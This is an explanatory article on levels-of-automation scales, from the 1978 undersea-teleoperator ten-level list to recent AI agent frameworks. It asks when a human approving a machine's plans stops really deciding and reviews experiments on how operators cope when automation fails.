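# Levels of automation as tests of when a tool becomes autonomous

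## When a person with a tool stops being the one who decides

Levels of automation are numbered ranks for how a person and a machine divide a task, from full human control to full machine control. The first scale, from 1978, had ten levels and was made for undersea manipulators. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI systems by risk, traces the line from that scale through the levels of driving automation to recent scales for AI. Designers mostly use such scales to describe a machine or to choose safeguards for it. It is harder to use them to find the point at which a person steering a powerful machine no longer decides what it does.

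Suppose a software engineer asks an AI system to move her company's customer records to a new database. The system works for an hour. It reads the old code, tries the transfer on a copy and writes a plan of forty steps. The engineer reads the summary for twenty seconds and clicks "approve", and the forty steps run. On paper she made the decision. Yet nearly every choice inside the plan came from the system, and she saw only a few of them. The case is invented, though some people already work in a similar way. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, describes setting several research agents to work from a coffee shop and then going for a hike while they read thousands of papers and put together reports for him. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.)

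### The claim that AI should stay a tool

Cases like the engineer's matter to a long-running argument about AI safety. Many researchers fear that capable machines will pursue their own goals. One proposed answer is to build AI only as a tool that people steer, so that a person always sets the goals.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, defends a version of this under the name defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people and spread power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that human feedback at each step of a decision leaves less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI, and so lowers the chance that the AI will act against human values. In *d/acc* (2025), he asks developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", machines that respond regularly to their user's intent and so would not cause a catastrophe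 unless the user wanted one.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants humanity to build "Tool AI" instead of artificial general intelligence. His chapter *Engineering the future* sets two conditions for meaningful human control. People must stay centrally involved and make the key decisions, and any part of the system that runs autonomously must come with a guarantee on its scope of action, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

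In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen objects that such tools will not stay tools, for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than that step's share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the algorithm can never make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor without an overseer wins. In chess, the human's role shrank in stages. Grandmasters at first chose the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Weaker players later picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

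Under Amdahl's law, the speed gained by dropping the engineer's check depends on the check's share of the total time. The system takes an hour to plan, so if she spent another hour checking the plan, dropping her check would double the pace of work. Her actual twenty seconds take about half of one percent of the total, so dropping them gains almost nothing. Companies therefore face commercial pressure to cut careful checking long before they face pressure to cut the click, and they can keep requiring a person's approval after it has stopped involving much checking. If the system learned to plan in one minute, even the twenty seconds would make up a quarter of the total.

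Gwern's technical reason is that a system learns better when it chooses its own data, experiments and computing time than when these are fixed in advance. He adds that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always imitate one by only giving advice. This shows only that an agent can do at least as well, as he partly concedes. His best example of an agent doing better is AlphaGo, which went from professional to superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. But AlphaGo acted only on a Go board, and once trained it can simply suggest moves to a human player. Aguirre lists it among the least troubling systems, describing it as capable but narrow and very controllable. A system can be free to act during training without being given that freedom afterwards, so the technical argument weakens the tool proposal less than the economic one does.

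Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, disputes the economic argument, claiming that narrow tools will win in the market despite the benefits of agency. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, agrees with Gwern that laboratories try to make their systems act on their own because users want that and it makes business sense. Aguirre could accept all of this, since he wants rules to hold back what competition would otherwise produce, and Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. Buterin concedes that no group of people working tools by hand could hold its own against a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster, and he looks to brain-computer interfaces to close the gap. By 2026, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, he takes agents for granted and asks when they should wait for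 a human to confirm.

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the person steering a tool actually decides what happens. The tool is safe in the intended sense only if that is true. If the engineer would have clicked to approve any plausible summary, the goal may still be hers, but she is no longer checking how the tool pursues it.

### Tool use, automation and autonomy

In tool use, a person decides what to do and the machine does it or helps. Automation is broader and covers any work a machine does that a person would otherwise do, whoever decided on it. A thermostat controls a boiler automatically, but it doesn't run the house. Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides on and carries out actions without a person's involvement. An AI agent is an AI system with tools, meaning software it can call, that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. The operator is the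 person who uses or supervises any of these systems.

Holden Karnofsky, who raised the idea of tool AI in 2011 and whom Gwern quotes at length, distinguished tools from agents by what they do with an answer. Both first work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. A tool then displays that action for a person to use or discard, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries it out. The database system displays its proposed action and, once the engineer clicks to approve it, carries it out. By Karnofsky's test, the system is a tool until the approval and an agent immediately afterward, so the approval is the step that matters most.

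Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A program that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer meant the agent to operate without its user. Under this definition a developer can set an agent's autonomy, but users may still run the product differently. For example, a developer may build in a careful review that every customer clicks through. It therefore helps to distinguish the assigned level, which a designer, maker or assessor gives a system, from the level in use, at which people actually run it. The threshold is the point on a scale at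 which tool use is supposed to become autonomy, and a system can be below it by assignment and above it in use.

### Authority, ability and understanding

A person in the engineer's position can lose the authority to decide, the practical ability to notice and stop a wrong action, and the understanding needed to judge the action. Suppose step 31 of the plan deletes an "old copy" of the records that is actually the only backup.

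- She can lose the authority alone. The company has ruled that the system sets the schedule and that engineers may not interrupt it. She knows what the copy is, sees the deletion coming and has a stop button that works, but she may not press it.
- She can lose the ability alone. The decision is hers and she knows the database thoroughly, but the forty steps finish in two seconds, before any human hand could reach the button.
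- She can lose the understanding alone. The system pauses before each step, the button works and the company leaves everything to her. She joined last month, the label reads "old copy", and she says yes.

The backup is gone in each case, but the repairs differ. The company could restore her authority with one sentence in a rulebook. Her ability depends on how engineers build the system and how much time it leaves her, and her understanding depends on training and experience. A rule that merely requires a human decision-maker provides only authority, the easiest of the three to restore.

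Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar division by starting from moral responsibility. They hold that oversight works only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They call controls that make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work, "pseudo-options". Self-control includes staying attentive, which they doubt an ordinary person could do while monitoring an uneventful fleet of driverless vehicles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise lists authority, expertise and awareness of the situation as separate parts of an overseer's capacity, and it separates these from whether any intervention is available and worth its drawbacks at that moment.

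These losses are separable in principle but may occur together in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports on people overseeing an AI system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These results measure what participants felt, not what they knew, but they suggest that taking away people's options also changes how they see their own knowledge and causal role.

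Several standard terms describe how these losses come about. A machine that needs approval acts only after the person says yes, while one subject to a veto acts unless the person says no in time. If the engineer goes to lunch without answering, the records stay where they are under approval, but under a veto the machine finishes the migration before she returns.

An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of what the system is doing and is slow to take over. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "human-out-of-the-loop" differently, as the name for its highest level of machine autonomy. That use describes how control is divided between person and machine, not the operator's state of mind. An operator can be out of the loop in the first sense while still giving every approval.

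Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can occur even when the system is not advanced. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes a risk of over-reliance at Level 1 of a widely used scale for AI, below the level at which the AI serves as a consultant. Deskilling, the decline of a skill in people who let a machine do the work, happens more slowly and weakens their understanding. It can affect doctors, pilots and others while they remain formally in charge.

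### Ranks without distances

A scale of automation is ordinal: it puts arrangements in order without measuring the distance between them. Take a simple scale with four levels.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests an action and leaves it to the person |
| 2 | Acts after approval |
| 3 | Acts unless the person vetoes |
| 4 | Acts and reports afterwards |

Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 means the tool acts if the person doesn't respond, instead of waiting for approval. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the person's chance to prevent the action. These two changes aren't necessarily equal in size, and the size of each can vary. Level 3 is close to Level 2 if the person has a day to veto the action, but it is effectively Level 4 if they have only two seconds.

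Arithmetic on such numbers can therefore mislead. Suppose one firm runs a system at Level 1 and another at Level 4, for an average of 2.5, while its rival runs two systems at Level 2, for an average of 2. The first firm looks more automated. Renumbering the four levels as 1, 5, 6 and 7 keeps their order, which is all an ordinal scale records, but the first firm now averages 4 and the rival 5, so the rival looks more automated. Order alone is enough for some purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* requires stricter governance at higher levels, and that rule works whatever the distances between levels. Claims that a system is "twice as autonomous", or that each additional level adds one unit of risk, need evidence from outside the scale.

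It is also hard to capture three separate losses in a single ranking. A novice who must approve every step keeps more authority than an expert with a veto, but probably less understanding. Anyone who ranks one of these arrangements above the other has decided which loss matters more, often without saying so.

### Three questions for any case

Whether an arrangement counts as tool use or autonomy depends first on where its scale draws the line. Scales tend to draw it based on who has authority, because rules and product manuals state who may approve or reject a decision. By that standard, the engineer is using a tool.

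The person chose the goal, which is a substantial contribution, and clicked to approve the plan. To find out whether her approval affected the outcome, one would look for plans she changed or refused and consider what would have happened without her.

The remaining question is whether she still understood the plan well enough to explain it, spot the backup at step 31, or finish the job herself if the system had stopped halfway. Records rarely show this, because an engineer who has approved five hundred plans without altering one may have a very good system or may have stopped reading the plans. Her employer could find out by including a faulty plan among the sound ones and seeing whether she catches it.

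## The 1978 ten-level scale for undersea manipulators

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how a person on a ship could control a mechanical arm on the seabed. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance, usually because the place is dangerous or hard to reach. The 188-page report covers vehicles, communication links, programming languages and human operators, and the ten levels appear in a table near the end.

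### A computer at the far end of a bad link

By the 1970s, commercial divers were reaching the limits of what their bodies and safety equipment could withstand, and many had died in the North Sea. Remote arms could go deeper, but they were clumsy, and cameras showed little in murky water. Vehicles without a cable were even harder to control because they had to send data by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second. At a depth of 3,000 metres, the operator sees the result of a movement at least four seconds after ordering it.

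Pictures also take a long time to send. Over a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, a picture of 256 by 256 dots in 256 shades of grey takes about 52 seconds. A picture of 128 by 128 dots in 16 shades takes about 7 seconds, but a bolt may look like a smudge. An MIT master's thesis, *Video Resolution, Frame Rate and Grayscale Tradeoffs Under Limited Bandwidth* (1979), is about this tradeoff.

Someone steering the arm by hand over such a link has to move it a little, wait to see the result, and move it again. A computer beside the arm can react to a slipping grip at once. Nobody at the time could build a robot to handle varied undersea jobs alone, so Sheridan's laboratory worked on supervisory control, in which a person gives occasional commands and a computer runs the machine in between.

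T. L. Brooks, a student there, was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator entered a short program with buttons. The arm gripped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a limit the operator had set, the nut was still on its thread, and the arm turned it again. Otherwise the nut was off, and control returned to the operator. She could also take over at any time by pulling the control stick. She chose the job, the procedure and the force limit, and the computer determined how many turns the nut needed.

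### Ten levels in two wordings

Under supervisory control, the computer can do anywhere from a little of the work to nearly all of it, and the ten levels rank these possibilities. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reprints the original list. Many later writers instead use the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which also has ten levels but words them differently. Here are both lists in paraphrase.

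| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
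| 4 | The computer picks an action, which the person may or may not do | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
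| 7 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then has to tell the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request | The computer acts and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and, if it does it, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

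The biggest change is at level 10. In the 1978 wording, the computer gains the power to decide whether the job should be done at all. It might refuse the job, or do it and report every detail. In the 2000 wording, the computer decides "everything" and ignores people, and whether to do the job is no longer mentioned separately. The later list therefore doesn't show that at levels 1 to 9 of the original, somebody else has already decided that there is a job to do.

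Level 6 also changed. Sheridan and Verplank gave the person plenty of time to stop the machine, while Parasuraman and colleagues gave a limited time, which could be an hour or a second. A system that allows two seconds therefore fits level 6 of the later list but not of the earlier one. This difference is relevant to Patriot missile crews in 2003.

Even with the wording fixed, people can disagree about which level a machine is on, and Tsamados and colleagues complain that there is no proper guidance on applying the levels to different settings. Brooks's nut program is at level 1 if one starts when the operator began to write it, because she did everything up to handing the job over. It is closer to level 7 if one starts when she pressed the button to run it, because the computer then did the whole job and returned control.

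### Closing a valve on the seabed

In an invented example, a pipe is leaking and an operator on a ship wants to close a valve with an undersea arm. The arm could turn the valve's wheel with its gripper, fit a powered wrench or pull an emergency lever. The table follows the 1978 wording.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who picks | Who starts the action | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
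| 2 | Computer | Operator | Operator | She sees all three options beforehand |
| 3 | Computer | Operator, after the computer suggests the wrench | Operator | She sees the options and the suggestion beforehand |
| 4 | Computer | Computer picks the wrench, and she can decline | Operator | She sees the computer's choice beforehand |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Computer, once she says yes | She sees the computer's choice beforehand |
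| 6 | Computer | Computer | Computer, unless she stops it | She gets notice in plenty of time |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Computer | She gets a report once the valve is shut |

The computer takes over different parts of the decision at different levels. It finds the options from level 2 on, suggests one at level 3, chooses one at level 4, and starts the action at level 5. From level 7, the operator hears about the action only afterwards. At every level, she is the one who wanted the valve closed, so she always decides if deciding means choosing the goal. If it means choosing the method, she has stopped deciding by level 5, where she can only accept or refuse the computer's choice.

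### Where the line could fall

The 1978 list doesn't mark a point at which the person stops being in charge, so anyone who wants a threshold has to argue for one.

The earliest point on the scale where a tool could plausibly be called autonomous is where the computer first suggests an action. If it recommends a wrench, the operator may spend her time judging that choice and never consider a lever. Automation bias could start this way, long before the machine can act without her. But a suggestion can shape a decision without making it, and under a threshold this low, a car's route planner would count as autonomous even if the driver ignored half its advice.

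One could also draw the line at approval, between levels 4 and 5. Up to level 4 the operator has to give the command herself, so she must at least know what it is. At level 5 the computer has everything ready and needs only her approval. Karnofsky's test, which separates a tool that displays its answer from an agent that carries it out, also supports drawing the line here. But the step looks smaller in the 1978 wording, because the computer already carries out the job at level 1 and level 5 changes only who gives the order to begin.

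The argument for putting the threshold at the veto is that the operator's silence then counts as consent. An engineer can test for this by cutting the link to the ship just after the computer announces its plan, without having to assess how attentive the operator was. At level 5 the valve stays open, and at level 6 the arm closes it. That makes the veto the clearest line on the scale for authority over a single action. It is still a poor measure of the operator's judgement, since an operator with a day to object may examine a plan more closely than one who approves fifty plans an hour.

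Someone who thinks of control as the power to prevent actions would not call the tool autonomous until level 7, where the operator hears about an action only afterwards. A manager who could have stopped a deputy but let her go ahead is still responsible in the ordinary sense. How much control the operator loses at level 7 depends on the action. She can reopen a valve after reading the report, but if the arm has cut a pipe, she can't undo it.

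The last level usually proposed as the point where a tool becomes autonomous is level 9, where the computer decides what to report. Drawing the line there makes most sense for a long series of jobs. An operator who gets accurate reports on a hundred valves can change the instructions or withdraw the machine before it reaches the next one. If the computer chooses what she hears, she may never learn that something needs correcting. Some versions of the scale have no such level, including the eight-level revision in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, which goes straight from a computer that acts and informs the person to one that does everything autonomously.

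There is also a case for treating level 10, in its original wording, as the point where a tool becomes autonomous, because it is the first level at which the machine chooses the job. A level-9 machine is still doing a job that someone gave it, even if it hides what it did. This threshold fits the definition of a tool, but it protects people poorly, because a machine that picks its own methods and hides the results could do a lot of damage while doing a job someone else chose.

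Existing systems may leave much of the scale unused. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software that shares the work of analysing data with its user. It found only five of the levels in the systems it reviewed. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the person. None of the reviewed systems reached level 9, so the argument over that level did not yet apply to them.

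### Picking three from a thousand

At level 2 the computer generates the options and the operator selects one. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much she decides. A choice among N equally likely options settles log₂(N) bits, where one bit is a choice between two.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 ways to grip and turn the valve, all equally likely to be chosen given what is known beforehand. Choosing one takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1000). The computer narrows the 1,000 ways to 3, and the operator picks one of those.

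- The computer settles log₂(1000/3), about 8.4 bits.
- The operator settles log₂(3), about 1.6 bits.

The operator has done about 16 percent of the selecting, although on the scale she is the one who selects. To settle half the bits, she would need a list of about 32 options, the square root of 1,000, and few people would read 32 gripping plans carefully. If she can only accept or refuse a single proposal, she settles at most one bit, and only when she is equally likely to do either. If she accepts 99 proposals in every 100, she settles about 0.08 bits per proposal on average.

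In the 1978 list, a computer that shows all 1,000 options and one that shows 3 would both be at level 2. Parasuraman and colleagues reworded the list in 2000, putting the complete set at level 2 and a shortened list at level 3, but they don't distinguish a cut to 3 options from a cut to 300. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* describes these lower levels as giving the user "a strategically curated set", and a lot depends on who curated it and by what rule.

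The 16 percent shouldn't be read as a share of the responsibility, because a measure in bits depends only on the number of options, not on their importance. If 990 of the discarded plans differed only by a degree in the angle of the gripper, and the three remaining plans were to close the valve, leave it open or cut the pipe, the operator would have made nearly every choice that mattered. The computer would have made the important choice if it had discarded the only safe plan and left three that would all break the valve.

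If the operator can also reject all three plans, she has four possible answers, which raises her share only to log₂(4), or 2 bits. But rejecting all three sends the computer back to search again, and can prevent an accident that she could not have prevented by choosing among them. The calculation also ignores where the filter came from. If she had told the computer to drop every plan above a certain force, some of the computer's 8.4 bits would follow from her instruction. Brooks's operator did something similar when she set the force limit for the nut.

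### One number becomes a profile

A short list is only one way for a machine to shape a decision that a person then makes. It can also choose which camera pictures she sees, or tell her that the valve is stuck when it isn't. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

- acquiring information, such as pointing the cameras and recording the pressure;
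- analysing it, such as working out from the pressure whether the valve is stuck;
- selecting a decision, such as using the wrench;
- carrying it out.

The ten levels mainly describe how an action is selected. Two vehicles are both at level 4 if their computers propose the wrench and leave the operator free to refuse. But one might show her live video from every camera and leave her to work out whether the valve is stuck, while the other shows a drawing and the words "valve free to turn". If the drawing is wrong, the second operator has far less information to judge by. Rating the four stages separately gives each vehicle a profile, and these profiles differ at the first two stages.

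*Algorithms in the court* uses similar stages for judges and describes the levels separately for each stage. When the computer fully automates the first stage, it gathers, filters and ranks the data without displaying any of it. A judge with such a system could still write every ruling herself and keep all her authority, but she would be deciding cases on material she had never seen.

In Endsley's slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, designers choose a level of automation for each function, such as recognising objects or guiding the vehicle, and the level can change over time as needed. An operator might leave the steering to the computer in open water and take it back near the pipe.

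Four numbers describe a system better than one, and later researchers used the stages to compare experiments on how operators cope when automation fails. But four numbers also make a threshold harder to find. If each stage had ten levels, there would be 10,000 possible profiles. Many pairs would have no natural order, because one profile is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. For example, a system that hides its data but leaves the choice to the operator can't be ranked this way against one that shows her everything and then acts without her. Someone would again have to weigh one loss against another to draw a single line through all the profiles.

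### People and machines that depend on each other

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object to the idea behind both the list and the profile, that one can divide a task into parts and assign each to the person or the machine. In their view, the two depend on each other throughout. While the arm turns the valve, the computer holds the vehicle steady against the current and measures the resistance. The operator notices rust on the stem and remembers that this type of valve tends to snap. Each needs this information from the other. A label such as "level 5" records that the operator approved the action at the start but omits what the two need from each other afterwards.

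Sheridan's laboratory distinguished trading control, where the person hands a task over to the computer, from sharing it, where both work on the same task at the same time. The ten levels fit trading much better because they specify who proposes, who starts and who reports, but barely describe two parties who keep adjusting to each other as they work.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call their alternative coactive design. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, it defines automation by its interaction with the person and uses an analysis of their interdependence to work out what designers should automate. It asks for three properties, which apply in both directions:

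- Observability means that each side can see what it needs to know about the other's state and about the task. The operator can see the resistance rising, and the computer has some way to receive her warning about the rust.
- Predictability means that each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. She knows that the arm will stop at a set force and won't twist the stem off.
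- Directability means that each can influence what the other does. She can tell the arm to go slower halfway through, without cancelling the job.

An operator needs observability and predictability to understand and judge a machine's action, and directability to change it. These properties also give a designer something specific to fix, such as a missing force display. But they don't form a scale, and no amount of observability marks the point where a tool becomes autonomous. Someone who fully accepts the objection would probably stop looking for a threshold and ask whether this operator can follow and correct this machine during this job.

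David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on levels of automation for decades, defended them in a 2018 journal debate. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, report two of his reasons: levels are handy, and researchers have nothing ready to replace them. They reply that a model with poor predictions isn't handy, and that waiting for a replacement makes it harder to find one. They also cite people who tried to use levels at work. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots and later gave them up, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on separately and in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding the levels useful for automated drilling, and nobody said yes. (The same society hosts PetroWiki,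 which still recommends the list as the most comprehensive one.)

The airline case is strong evidence against using levels as rules for operating a machine, since the airlines had trained and flown with them before changing course. The silence at the workshop is weaker evidence because it reflects only the people in one room. Neither case rules out using levels at the start of a project, when engineers want to see the possible arrangements before choosing one. Defenders of levels now hold roughly this position. Kaber places levels in the early concept phase, where they help designers list feasible ways to divide the work, and adds coactive design later, for detailed design and prototype trials. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* keeps levels as one design choice among several, alongside automation that adapts during use and how detailed the person's commands should be.

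Sheridan has similarly conceded that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). If designers use the scale mainly to lay out their choices, the number they settle on is an assigned level, which may differ from the level in use.

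## Experiments on how operators cope when automation fails

The 1978 scale ranks machines by who proposes an action, who starts it and who is told about it. It doesn't show whether the operator could still do the job if the computer stopped working. If experiments found a level above which people can no longer take over, that level would make a good threshold for autonomy, because it would depend on what the operator can do and understand as well as what she is allowed to do.

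### Why watching a machine is poor preparation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to expect such a loss. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls a continuous process. Designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including stepping in when something goes wrong.

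When automation fails, the operator has to take over with less practice. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the computer may control the plant like a novice. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, which require more skill than usual.

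Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over from a computer within seconds can't do that. She also can't stay ready by watching the screens all day, because people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

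Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The engineer who approved forty steps after reading a summary was in much the same position.

Bainbridge attributes the damage to how rarely the operator has to act or think, rather than to a particular level of automation, so a very reliable machine at level 5 could leave an operator less prepared than an unreliable one at level 7. She concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, and suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide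 one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. Changing the level wouldn't help with such failures, since even an operator already in manual control couldn't respond in time.

### Freezing the simulation

Researchers who test these ideas usually measure situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of the relevant facts, what they mean and what will probably happen next. Mica Endsley developed a technique in which the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator questions. An operator closing a valve on the seabed might have to say whether the valve is open, whether it is stuck and what the pressure will be in a minute. The experimenter then compares her answers with the true state of the simulation, which can reveal that she knows less than she thinks. The technique can also overstate her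 awareness, because an operator who expects questions may study the displays more closely than she would at work.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave students a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations in a specialised field. They varied how much control the students kept, and then the expert system failed. Students with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept an intermediate amount of control stayed more aware than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that students followed what the system was doing instead of working out the answer themselves.

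Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divided control into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed a simulated control task with different combinations of these functions automated, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people gained most from having the machine carry out the chosen action, but this arrangement made it harder for them to recover after a failure. When the machine selected the option, they had a lower workload and higher awareness of the situation, but performed only slightly better.

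These results are hard to fit on one scale. Endsley and Kiris's students did better after a failure when they had kept some part in the decision. In the 1999 experiment, operators had better awareness when they handed over the selection, and handing over the execution caused the problems. People and machines also did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone, so an intermediate arrangement isn't always a safe compromise.

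### Pooling eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a pattern that might explain such mixed results. The more a machine does (the higher its degree of automation, or DOA), the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They and a co-author had looked for it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

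The experiments covered tasks from process control to aviation, so the researchers needed a common way to rank automation. They based the ranking on the four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out an action. A machine had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage, worked at a later stage, or both. This rule can't rank some pairs of machines, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

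The researchers then ranked the results within each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people recover best with low automation, less well with medium and worst with high. All three pairs are in the opposite order, so tau is −1. If medium and high swap places, one pair is in the same order and two are in the opposite order, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

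Here are the average results. Each p-value is the probability of getting an average at least that far in the predicted direction if the degree of automation made no difference.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a side task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
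| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The best-supported result is the benefit while the automation worked, and the drawbacks are less certain. Five of the 11 experiments on awareness found a loss as automation increased, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and stayed the same in four.

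The meta-analysis therefore supports a gradual trade-off more than a sharp line between safe and dangerous levels. It concluded that each step up in automation seemed to add some risk, and rejected the simple rule that a medium degree is best.

### A boundary at the choice of action

The researchers also proposed that the trade-off becomes much steeper when automation goes from helping to assess a situation to helping to choose or carry out an action. In a hospital, a computer would cross this boundary if it recommended a treatment as well as working out a diagnosis. In the six of the 18 experiments that compared machines on both sides of the boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with −0.34 after a breakdown in the full set.

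This is the strongest empirical candidate for a threshold. It comes from how people performed, whereas the lines drawn through the ten levels mostly come from arguments about what "deciding" means. A plausible explanation starts from psychologists' finding that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses her own actions has to keep using what she knows about the current situation, so she may be better prepared when the machine stops.

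On the 1978 list, the boundary falls somewhere around levels 2 and 3, where the computer begins to work out the options and suggest one, well below the level at which it can act on its own. An operator could cross the boundary while still formally making every decision, so a company that checks only who gives approval wouldn't notice any change.

However, the reported tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence for the boundary than it looks. The researchers searched for the boundary after collecting the results, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Those two had taus of −0.82 and −1, which average close to the reported value. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. One of the experiments found no effect on awareness, although a loss of awareness is supposed to explain the poor recovery.

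Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. If recovery took 10, 11 and 12 seconds at three degrees of automation and every difference was significant, tau would be −1. It would also be −1 if recovery took 10 seconds, one minute and ten minutes, but only this second set of times would suggest that people could no longer take over in practice.

The recovery measure covered complete breakdowns, in which people had to resume the task by hand. The engineer moving customer records faced a different kind of failure, because her system kept running and proposed deleting the only backup. The meta-analysis counted mistakes like following wrong advice as signs of low awareness. This includes such mistakes in the analysis, but it also makes "awareness" partly a measure of performance, so a link between low awareness and poor performance is less surprising.

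*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) used a combat flying task. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This gives some indirect support to the idea that choosing keeps people engaged, though slower monitoring is not the same as failing to take over.

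### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning object that results from students with a few hours of training may not carry over to professionals in complex jobs. They looked separately at the other four experiments, which tested air traffic controllers, airline pilots and two groups of military personnel. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of more automation. Three of the four measured awareness, and none of them found a loss. Some of the military personnel weren't doing their usual work, so the sample of professionals is small, but these four experiments come closest to testing real operators and they don't show the trade-off.

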